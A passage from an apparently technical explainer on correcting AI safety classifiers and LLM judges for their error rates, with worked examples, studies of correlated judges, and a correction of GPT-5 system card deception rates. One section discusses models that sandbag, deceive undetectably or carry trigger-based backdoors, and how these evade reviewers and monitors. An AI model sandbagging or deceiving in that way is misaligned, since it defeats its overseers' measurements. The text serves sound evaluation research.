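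In *A Comparison of Joint and Stepwise Dynamic Cognitive Diagnostic Models*, Ma, Ushakova and colleagues (2026) tested a correction of this kind when estimating how students' characteristics affect their chance of acquiring a skill between two tests. In the largest simulation, with 600 students and 30 questions, the average error for one skill was 0.489 with the corrected three-step method and 0.063 with a joint model. Misclassification can hardly explain the whole difference, because both methods identified more than 99% of the students' skills correctly. The joint model also used prior distributions that pulled its coefficients towards zero, which probably helped when few students changed. The result is a reason for caution about estimates of change, but it is weaker evidence that joint estimation handles misclassification better.

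### When the classifier's errors differ

The corrections all assume that, among transcripts of the same true class, the chance of a flag does not depend on the model, version, condition or feature under study. Latent class researchers make the equivalent assumption that indicators depend only on the class. Kuha and Bakk note that the first step can use entirely different data from the second, but only if the indicators work the same way in both datasets.

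Lyrvall and Clouth's health classes show how the condition might fail. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses than equally ill people who go often. If men saw doctors less often than women, men would look healthier than they are. A correction that used the same error rates for both sexes would not fix these errors, which statisticians call differential.

In safety work, retraining a model can easily cause differential error. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 2% but the failures become subtler, so the classifier's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50% while its false positive rate stays at 3%. The classifier then flags 0.50 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or 3.94% of transcripts. An evaluator who applies the old error rates gets (0.0394 − 0.03) / 0.77, or 1.22%, and would report that failures had fallen by 39%. The raw flagged share falls by only 13%, so the correction exaggerates the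 false improvement.

The error can also reverse a comparison. If the failure rate rose from 2% to 3% while sensitivity fell to 40%, the classifier would flag 4.11% of transcripts, down from 4.54%, and the corrected rate would fall to 1.44%.

Checking the new flags would not expose the problem, because the share that are genuine failures is nearly the same in both cases. It is about 25.4% if sensitivity has dropped to 50%, and 24.8% if the failure rate has really fallen to 1.22% with the old error rates unchanged. The evaluator has to check unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten failures if sensitivity has dropped, but two or three if the error rates are unchanged.

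When failures are rare, changes in specificity are even more dangerous than changes in sensitivity. A fall in specificity from 97% to 96.4% would raise the corrected rate from 2% to about 2.8%, an error as large as the one from the 30-point drop in sensitivity. A new version could cause such a fall by writing about hacking or deception more often, without doing either.

Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which two systems have the same true jailbreak success rate of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet it reports a success rate of 0.46 for the first and 0.60 for the second. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. The comparison is unfair despite the equal accuracy because the judge's errors are mostly missed jailbreaks on the first system and mostly false alarms on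 the second.

Correcting both systems with the same error rates would make this comparison worse. If the evaluator measured the judge's error rates on the first system and used them to correct both, the corrected failure rate would be 0.50 for the first system, which is its true rate, and (0.60 + 0.84 − 1) / 0.60, or 0.73, for the second. The false gap between them would grow from 14 points to 23.

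Chouldechova and colleagues' example is hypothetical, but they also list published cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success rates fell as models wrote longer responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the judge's error rates may vary with length. Other researchers have documented judges that favour their own outputs.

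A judge's accuracy can depend on the attack as much as on the model. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge flagged responses containing only special tokens, such as the end-of-text token, and filtered these out. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each jailbreak, which they say jailbreaking studies rarely do.

### Sharing one labelled sample between models

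Evaluators have a strong incentive to assume that the error rates are the same. Fiedler shows that, when two models share a labelled sample, specificity drops out of the corrected difference:

difference in failure rates = difference in flagged shares / J.

An error in the measured specificity raises or lowers both corrected rates by nearly the same amount, so it mostly cancels in the difference between them. In the comparison of 4% and 1%, with 500 labels of each kind, the margin is about ±1.9 points on each rate but ±0.29 points on the difference. One labelled sample can therefore support precise comparisons among any number of models, provided the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on all of them.

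If it does not, the error in the corrected rate for model A, when the labels come from model B, is

[π × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π) × (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B,

where π is model A's true rate and Se and Sp are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on each model. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch, so a weak classifier makes sharing riskier. No choice of formula avoids this. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ has to give unbiased results from a shared sample, it turns into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

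Fiedler tested sharing a correction between models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions whose answer key supplies the true labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two larger models judged their reasoning with the final answer removed. One-third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The shared correction used only the labels for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one without labels. The data concern correct answers, about three-quarters of the total, rather than safety failures.

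In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives the estimated difference in points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
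| PPI++, labels for each model | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The raw scores ranked Qwen above Gemma, although Gemma was more accurate. The shared correction made Qwen's lead much larger, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Perhaps more of Gemma's correct answers came with reasoning that the judge rejected as incomplete. The shared correction treated these rejections as evidence of wrong answers and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%, when it was 77%.

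Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence but made the Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right with the same total number of labels as the shared correction. It still overstated Gemma's lead, and with Mistral Large as the judge, its interval did not contain the true difference.

Fiedler recommends two checks before trusting a comparison: whether J is large enough on each model, and whether the difference in J between models (ΔJ) is close to zero, with a confidence interval for both. In biology, both judges clearly failed the second check. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma, and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

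Sharing a correction can still mislead when the second check is passed, as Fiedler acknowledges. In maths, the two models were almost tied, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero for both judges. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and the intervals for both of these gaps excluded zero.

ΔJ can also miss large differences in sensitivity and specificity, because a higher value of one can offset a lower value of the other. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, J is 0.6 on both systems, so ΔJ is zero. Fiedler's engineering questions come close to being a real example of this. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but specificity was 64% on Gemma's answers and 80% on Qwen's, a difference well beyond chance. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2.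 Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is safer, and Fiedler also asks evaluators to report both.

For rare failures, the specificity comparison matters most, and it requires many labels. In the running example, measuring the difference in specificity between two models to within half a percentage point takes about 9,000 labelled non-failures from each. A difference that small could still shift a corrected failure rate by about 0.6 points. An evaluator who can collect that many labels for every model does not need to assume equal error rates, because they can use the same labels to measure each model's failure rate directly.

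### Regression with labels from every condition

When the classifier's error rates may differ between conditions, the evaluator can correct for this by having people label a random sample of outputs from each condition. For a simple comparison, the evaluator can then apply the two-stratum estimator or PPI++ to each condition and subtract one estimate from the other. A regression is more useful when the conditions differ in other ways. For example, if the new version received harder tasks, the evaluator can use a regression to compare the versions on tasks of equal difficulty.

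In 2023, Naoki Egami, Musashi Hinck, Brandon Stewart and Hanying Wei proposed a method for regressions of this kind, called design-based supervised learning. They had in mind social scientists who label texts with a language model and then analyse the labels. The method replaces each classifier label with a corrected one:

corrected label = classifier's label + (human label − classifier's label) / chance of selection.

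The second term is zero for transcripts that people didn't label. Suppose people label a random 5,000 of the 100,000 transcripts, so each has a 5% chance of selection. A false flag among the 5,000 gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05, or −19, and a miss gets 20. All other transcripts keep the classifier's label. With a random sample like this one, the average of the corrected labels is the PPI estimate, so they add up to about 2,000 failures.

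Each transcript's corrected label equals the human label on average over the random selection, whatever mistakes the classifier makes and whatever they depend on. The method therefore works with differential error. In the version with subtler failures, the classifier flags 3,940 transcripts, and a sample of 5,000 contains 147 false flags and 50 misses. The corrected total is 3,940 − 147 × 20 + 50 × 20, which is again 2,000, so the evaluator would correctly conclude that the failure rate had not changed.

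The evaluator can then regress the corrected labels on version, task difficulty and other variables of interest. In an ordinary linear regression, the coefficient on version estimates the difference in failure rates between versions at equal difficulty. Standard logistic regression software usually rejects labels such as −19, but specialised software can still solve the underlying equations.

When failure is the explanatory variable, the evaluator should use the corrected labels as weights, as in BCH, rather than regress length on them. In that regression, the labels' extreme values would act as noise and shrink the 10-turn gap to about 0.3 turns, far worse than the 3.5 from the raw flags. With weights, the average length of failures is the sum of each length times its corrected label, divided by the sum of the labels. For non-failures, each weight is 1 minus the corrected label.

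The extreme values also make the estimate noisy. Starting from each transcript's estimated chance of being a failure, instead of its flag, can reduce this noise. So can labeling flagged transcripts at a higher rate than unflagged ones, which the formula allows because it divides by each transcript's own chance of selection. With separate random samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts in each condition, a simple comparison of conditions reduces to the two-stratum estimator.

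The table compares the cost of the main options for the two conditions with true failure rates of 4% and 1%.

| Method | Human labels in total | 95% margin on the difference (points) | Must the error rates be equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | 1,000 (half of them failures) | ±0.29 | Yes |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | 2,000 (half of them failures) | ±2.7 | No |
| Two-stratum, separate labels | 2,000 (a fifth of them flagged) | ±0.82 | No |
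| Two-stratum, separate labels | 10,000 (a fifth of them flagged) | ±0.38 | No |

Sharing labels gives the smallest margin of error for the fewest labels, but that margin assumes the classifier's error rates are the same on both sides of the comparison. A 0.3-point difference in specificity would add an error larger than the margin itself. With separate labels, the two-stratum estimator is the better choice. It easily detects a 3-point difference with 2,000 labels, which are also easier to collect because nobody has to find 1,000 failures first.

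Design-based supervised learning assumes that the human reviewers, rather than the classifier, are equally accurate across the versions being compared. If reviewers recognise 95% of the old version's failures but only 70% of the new version's subtler ones, and never mislabel a harmless transcript, a true failure rate of 2% in both versions would appear as a fall from 1.9% to 1.4%.

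## When people cannot supply reliable labels

All the corrections so far rely on reviewers who can tell a failure from a harmless output, and for some failures they can't. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, may leave a transcript that looks like an honest failed attempt. A deceptive answer can look like a sincere one. If the classifier misses the same failures as the reviewers, it agrees with their labels and looks more accurate than it is.

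### A blind spot shared by reviewers and the classifier

Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 failures in the running example (30%) are invisible to both reviewers and the classifier. The classifier flags 80% of the other 1,400 failures and, as before, 3% of the harmless transcripts. If reviewers read all 100,000 transcripts, they would produce this table:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
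| Labelled as failures | 1,120 | 280 | 1,400 |
| Labelled as harmless | 2,940 | 95,660 | 98,600 |

The second row includes the 600 hidden failures, all unflagged. This table still gives a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, but the true sensitivity is 1,120 out of 2,000, or 56%.

With labels from a random sample, Rogan–Gladen, PPI and the two-stratum estimator would all give a prevalence of about 1.4%, although the true prevalence is 2%. They agree because all three estimate the share of transcripts that reviewers would call failures, so their agreement doesn't show that the figure is right. With labels on 1,000 flagged and 4,000 unflagged transcripts, the two-stratum estimate has a margin of ±0.20 points. Its interval, 1.2% to 1.6%, excludes the true value, and more labels would only narrow it around 1.4%.

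Reviewers' mistakes are easier to find when the classifier doesn't share them. If reviewers missed 30% of failures at random while the classifier flagged 80% of all failures, the reviewers' labels would still give a failure rate of 1.4%. But 480 of the flags they rejected would be real failures, and rechecking the rejected flags could reveal some of them. If the classifier missed the same failures as the reviewers, none of the rejected flags would be a real failure.

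Medical testing has the same problem. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (2025) warns that a restrictive reference standard can raise a test's measured sensitivity, particularly if the standard is correlated with the test.

The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of failures that reviewers can recognise. A reported 1.4% could therefore mean a true rate of 1.4% if reviewers can recognise every failure, 2% if they cannot recognise 30% of failures, or 3.5% if they cannot recognise 60%.

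### Why deception is hard to label

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. The right label therefore depends on the model's beliefs and aims as well as its words.

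Labels can be wrong in both directions. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach and has a reason to conceal it from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was secure and described its own posture and steady voice. This response would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as a fiction exercise. When they asked Gemini to guess the job of someone who would write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

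In another test, the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A rule that labels every wrong answer as deception would include these responses, even though the model had disclosed what it did and why.

If a model writes in the reasoning before its answer that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. However, a model might deceive without writing down the intention, and anyone labeling from the reasoning would mark that output as honest. A classifier that reads the same reasoning would probably miss the same outputs, yet score well against those labels.

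Smith and colleagues recommend changing details of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes in the way a deceptive motive would predict. Each behaviour needs its own small research project, so this is more practical for a few dozen cases than for 5,000 transcripts. They give arguments and case studies but do not estimate how many deceptive outputs reviewers miss, so the 30% above is only an illustration.

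### Planting failures

An evaluator who creates failures on purpose knows their labels without needing a reviewer to recognise them. The evaluator can train a model to misbehave in a known way, and researchers call such a model a model organism. The evaluator can also edit a failure into a harmless transcript.

If 30% of the planted failures were as hard to detect as the hidden ones above, the classifier would catch 56% of the planted set. It flagged 4.06% of the real transcripts, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be (0.0406 − 0.03) / (0.56 − 0.03), or 2%, which is the true rate.

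The difficulty is making the planted failures resemble natural ones. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the medical version of this problem in 1978. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, they observed that a test's sensitivity and specificity could differ between groups of patients, for instance by severity of disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) add in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer.

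Research on drug-impaired driving offers a close parallel to planted failures. Police forces train examiners to recognise people who have taken drugs, and a laboratory study by Bigelow tested such examiners on volunteers who had received known doses. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports that, for every drug tested at more than one dose, the examiners were worse at spotting the lower dose. Bigelow had highlighted results from doses three and six times the usual prescription level, but these are weak evidence of how well the examiners would recognise someone who had taken a normal dose.

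Planted failures can be too obvious for similar reasons. Smith and colleagues discuss models that other researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, and ask whether these models deceive strategically or merely respond by reflex. A model that responds by reflex may do nothing to hide its misbehavior. With edited transcripts, a classifier might react to an inconsistency that the editing introduced instead of to the failure.

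Suppose the running example's 80% sensitivity was measured on planted failures, and natural failures are harder to catch. The table shows the corrected prevalence for the original flagged share of 4.54%, with specificity fixed at 97%.

| Assumed sensitivity | Corrected prevalence | Implied misses in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0% | 400 |
| 70% | 2.3% | 690 |
| 60% | 2.7% | 1,081 |
| 50% | 3.3% | 1,638 |
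| 40% | 4.2% | 2,497 |

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the estimate. Assuming a specificity of 98.7% instead of 97% would have about the same effect.

Planting failures at several levels of subtlety and reporting the classifier's sensitivity at each would be more informative than reporting one overall sensitivity. If the classifier caught 95% of blatant failures, 60% of subtle ones and 30% of very subtle ones, the corrected prevalence would be 1.7%, 2.7% or 5.7%, depending on which kind natural failures resembled. Any mixture of the three would give an estimate between 1.7% and 5.7%. The true rate could still be higher if some natural failures were harder to detect than the hardest planted ones.

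### Estimating error rates from disagreements

Statisticians have also developed methods that need no reference labels. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate several observers' error rates from how their answers agree and disagree. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates.

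A single classifier is not enough to estimate prevalence, because it provides only the flagged share, which depends on three unknowns: prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. A flagged share of 4.54% fits the running example, but it also fits a perfect classifier with a prevalence of 4.54%, or a prevalence of zero with a specificity of 95.46%. Running the classifier on more populations doesn't help, because each one adds one flagged share and one unknown prevalence, so there are always two more unknowns than measurements.

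When two classifiers label a transcript, there are four possible results (both flag it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does). The shares of transcripts with each result add up to 100%, so only three of the shares are free to vary. In general, *k* classifiers provide 2ᵏ − 1 free numbers in each population. If their errors are independent, the unknowns are two error rates per classifier and one prevalence per population.

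| Classifiers | Populations | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Having enough numbers is necessary but not sufficient. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a study of tests for cattle, lists three conditions for the Hui–Walter method:

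1. Prevalence differs between the populations.
2. Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in all of them.
3. The tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true status is known, one test's result gives no information about the other's.

The three-classifier method also requires the third condition and a nonzero J for every classifier. The data would fit equally well with "failure" and "harmless" swapped, so the evaluator has to assume that the classifiers flag failures more often than harmless outputs.

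With three classifiers, the method relies on how often they agree. Suppose each has the example's error rates and their errors are independent. About 1,027 of the 100,000 transcripts would then be flagged by all three. If the transcripts did not fall into distinct classes, three independent classifiers that each flag 4.54% would all flag the same transcript in only about nine cases. The excess suggests that there is a group of transcripts that all three tend to flag, and the method treats that group as the failures.

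Dawid and Skene's procedure is another EM algorithm:

1. Give each transcript a starting probability of being a failure, such as the share of classifiers that flagged it.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each classifier's error rates as if these probabilities were right.
3. Recalculate each transcript's probability from those estimates and its pattern of flags.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

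These methods also need a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated the Hui–Walter method for a cattle tuberculosis test. With 50,000 samples, the method could measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 points and a specificity of 99.9% to within about 0.4 points. In the running example, a 0.4-point error in specificity would move the corrected prevalence by half a point.

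### What happens when classifiers share errors

Suppose that 1,960 harmless transcripts discuss hacking in a way that makes all three classifiers flag them. The classifiers' other errors are independent, and each classifier still has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The Dawid–Skene method then estimates a prevalence of 3.8%, almost twice the true 2%. It also overestimates the classifiers' sensitivity, at 92%, and specificity, at 98.9%. These wrong estimates exactly match the observed share of transcripts with each pattern of flags, so no test of fit can detect the error.

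Shared misses have the opposite effect. If none of the three classifiers can detect the 600 hidden failures, the method estimates a prevalence of 1.4% and a sensitivity of 80%, just as the reviewers did. Adding more classifiers that miss the same failures would not change these estimates.

Using two populations creates another risk, which is that the classifiers may catch a larger share of failures in one than in the other. An evaluator might compare ordinary tasks, where 2% of transcripts are failures, with tasks designed to tempt the model, where 20% are failures and the failures may be more blatant. If two classifiers with independent errors each caught 80% of failures on the tempting tasks but only 60% on ordinary tasks, the Hui–Walter method would estimate a prevalence of 1.1% on ordinary tasks instead of 2%. The spectrum effect makes this problem hard to avoid, because populations with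 different failure rates may well have different kinds of failure.

### How often language-model judges make the same mistakes

Language-model judges are often wrong on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent among pairs with the same right answer and the same level of human disagreement, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

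Kohli converts the average correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of judges:

effective number = number of judges / [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation].

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Two-thirds of the pairs came from groups where people's disagreement was medium or high, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. The judges' errors might be less correlated on a task with clearer labels.

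In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for this task. The ten open-weight judges are five models with two prompts each, and the mixed panel uses one prompt per model.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
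|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three most accurate judges had the most strongly correlated errors, even though they came from three different companies. On a set of 300 pairs about safety, the correlation among their errors was 0.60. Using judges from several providers therefore does not guarantee independent errors. Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

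The effective number of judges describes how much independent information the votes contain. It does not show how far a latent class estimate is from the truth, and a low correlation can be misleading. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on up to 20% of pairs, chosen so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. The correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which implies an increase from 3.4 effective judges to 6.0. An evaluator with only the votes would have thought the panel had improved, although its majority decisions had become less reliable.

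### Models that allow for shared errors

A latent class model can include dependence between tests, but only by adding unknowns. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, used two antibody tests that measure the same biological process, so the researchers added terms for the extra agreement between them. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* models two COVID-19 tests in this way, with one extra term for infected people and one for everyone else. With three populations, the data provide nine free numbers and the model has seven unknowns under independence, so the two extra terms use up all the spare information.

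Ising models, which come from physics, extend this idea to many classifiers. They include a term for each pair of classifiers that describes how strongly a flag from one is associated with a flag from the other. In the most flexible version, these terms differ between failures and harmless outputs. With three classifiers, this version has 13 unknowns, but the observed flag patterns give only seven independent frequencies. The two counts first match at five classifiers, with 31 of each.

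Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that ignoring dependence between judges can cause errors that persist however many judges vote. In their example, every judge is right more often than not in both classes, but on a fixed share of the positive items most judges give the wrong answer together. A method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence and mislabels those items. A model that includes the dependence can detect the pattern, and its error rate approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

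Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested six judges on real data without using reference labels to fit the models. The flexible Ising model labelled 90% of items correctly in a test of relevance, 79% in a test of toxicity and 68% in a test of summaries. Weighted voting that assumed independence reached 82%, 72% and 61%. These results measure the accuracy of individual labels, not prevalence, and positive items were common in at least the toxicity and summary data, so the gains may not carry over to estimating a 2% failure rate.

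Ratings depend on each other even more when one judge answers the same question several times. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from seven open-weight models, which judged whether answers matched a reference solution. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

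Zhang and Martinez compared two latent class models across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and test set. The standard model assumes that a judge's ten ratings of the same item are independent given the true answer. When a judge gives the same answer all ten times, the model's estimate of that judge's error rate is therefore close to zero. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 cases.

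Their alternative, the beta-binomial model, gives each item its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a distribution that depends on the item's true class. One extra parameter controls how much these chances vary within a class. The model needs at least five ratings per item to estimate that parameter along with the others. On the balanced test set, its 95% intervals for prevalence and for the false acceptance rate each contained the true value in 90% of cases.

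That is a large improvement, but not enough for estimating how often rare failures occur. When J was above 0.8, the model's prevalence estimates were off by 2.7 percentage points on average, more than the 2% prevalence in the running example. When J was below 0.2, they were off by 33.5 points. In simulations with a true prevalence of 30% and a correlation of 0.9 between ratings, the model overestimated prevalence by about 8 points, and its intervals contained the true value only 44% of the time.

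A few trusted labels helped more than a better model. For judges with a J of about 0.16, labelling five to seven items cut the average error in the prevalence estimate from 28.6 to 3.0 points. This overstates the benefit, because Zhang and Martinez chose the items so that the labelled set had nearly the same class mix as the full set. Evaluators also lack trusted labels for hidden failures.

### Giving a range

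An evaluator who can't justify any model of the shared errors can still work out which prevalences fit the data, an approach economists call partial identification. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) applies it to panels of language models whose errors may depend on one another in any way. With no information about the error rates, every prevalence from 0 to 100% fits, however many models are used, because the flags might be unrelated to the truth. This is still the case if the evaluator assumes only that failures are at least as likely to be flagged as harmless outputs are, because that assumption allows flags that carry no information.

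Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity do narrow the range. If sensitivity is at least *a* and specificity is at least *b*, then

(flagged share + b − 1) / b ≤ prevalence ≤ flagged share / a,

with the ends cut off at 0 and 100%. The lower end describes a classifier that catches every failure and raises as many false alarms as *b* allows. The upper end describes one that raises no false alarms and misses as many failures as *a* allows.

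In the running example, suppose the hardest planted failures suggest a sensitivity of at least 40%, and 5,000 labelled non-failures support a specificity of at least 96.5%. The classifier flags 4.54% of outputs, so the lower end of the failure rate's range is (0.0454 − 0.035) / 0.965, or 1.1%, and the upper end is 0.0454 / 0.40, or 11.4%.

The upper end is needlessly high because it assumes that every flag is genuine. The same 5,000 labels indicate that specificity is at most about 97.5%. With that figure and a sensitivity of 40%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.0454 − 0.025) / 0.375, or 5.4%, so the range becomes 1.1% to 5.4%. This assumes that reviewers are right when they reject a flag. If some of the rejected flags were failures they didn't recognise, specificity could be higher than 97.5% and the true rate could be above 5.4%.

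Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tested their bounds on 1,000 responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 had labelled each response. With the models' measured error rates as minimums, the bounds put the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for uncertainty in those rates widened the range to 46.8% to 74.4%. GPT-4, the most accurate of the three, determined both ends, and the other two models did not narrow the range. Using only the number of models that labelled each response toxic, and not which ones, would have given 34.8% to 73.1%.

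An evaluator with the 1.1% to 5.4% range can best lower the upper end by learning more about the classifier's sensitivity. Evidence that the classifier catches at least 60% of natural failures would lower the upper end to 3.5%. Halving the uncertainty about specificity would lower it only to 4.8%, and would take about four times as many labelled non-failures.

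## What published safety evaluations report, and what correction changes

Developers publish many of their failure rates in system cards, the documents they release with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives enough detail to try correcting one of these rates. OpenAI used a monitor to detect deceptive responses from the reasoning that two models wrote before answering, in conversations chosen to represent real use. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The monitor flagged about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model and 4.8% from its predecessor, o3.

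Both figures are the shares the monitor flagged, not corrected for the monitor's errors. OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated its precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84%. OpenAI gave no specificity or margin of error with these estimates.

### Correcting GPT-5's deception rate

The share of responses that are genuine flags equals the flagged share times precision. It also equals prevalence times sensitivity, so

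prevalence = flagged share × precision / sensitivity.

For GPT-5, this is 0.021 × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%. The false flags and the misses nearly cancel. The same calculation gives 4.6% for o3.

The o3 figure assumes that the monitor's precision is 81% on both models, but precision normally rises with prevalence. If 81% is the precision on GPT-5 and the monitor's error rates are the same on both models, the false-positive rate is about 0.41%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for o3 is then (0.048 − 0.0041) / (0.84 − 0.0041), or 5.3%.

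The two estimates differ because they assume different numbers of false flags. With a precision of 81%, false flags make up 0.91% of all o3 responses. With a false-positive rate of 0.41%, they make up 0.39%, so more of the 4.8% is genuine and the monitor's precision on o3 is 92%. OpenAI could find out which estimate is closer by reading 200 of o3's flagged responses. About 162 would be genuine if the precision is 81%, and about 184 if it is 92%.

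A bigger problem is that OpenAI measured the 81% precision on a separate dataset. Precision depends on the share of conversations that are deceptive, and OpenAI does not give that share for the dataset. The table shows what different shares would imply if the monitor's error rates were the same on the dataset and on both models.

| Deceptive share of the test dataset | Implied false-positive rate | Corrected rate, GPT-5 | Corrected rate, o3 |
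|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.04% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2.19% | −0.1% | 3.2% |

If half of the dataset was deceptive, the implied false-positive rate would be almost 20% and both corrected rates would be far below zero. Since a rate can't be negative, the monitor's false-positive rate would have to be lower on ordinary traffic than on the dataset, perhaps because OpenAI chose harmless conversations for the dataset that were hard to judge. If OpenAI had published the monitor's specificity on ordinary traffic, readers would not have to guess at it.

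The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 is more certain than either model's deception rate. The gap is 3.2 or 3.3 percentage points in every row of the table, because a shared false-positive rate mostly cancels in the difference. The monitor could still have missed a larger share of GPT-5's deception than of o3's, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit when it could not complete a task and the remaining deception might have been subtler. At a false-positive rate of 0.41%, though, the two models would be equally deceptive only if the monitor caught just a third or so of GPT-5's deceptive responses.

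The rate also depends on what counts as deception. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, responses that ignore an instruction to cite sources, but OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite.

OpenAI also tested both models on tasks designed to elicit deception, and the rates were much higher. When the researchers removed the images from questions about charts, they classified 9% of GPT-5's responses and 87% of o3's as deceptive. Correcting the 87% with the monitor's error rates would give 104%, which is impossible. The monitor's 84% sensitivity therefore does not apply to this test, either because the test used a different classifier or because deception about a missing image is easier to detect than deception in ordinary conversations.

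### Estimates from resampled traffic

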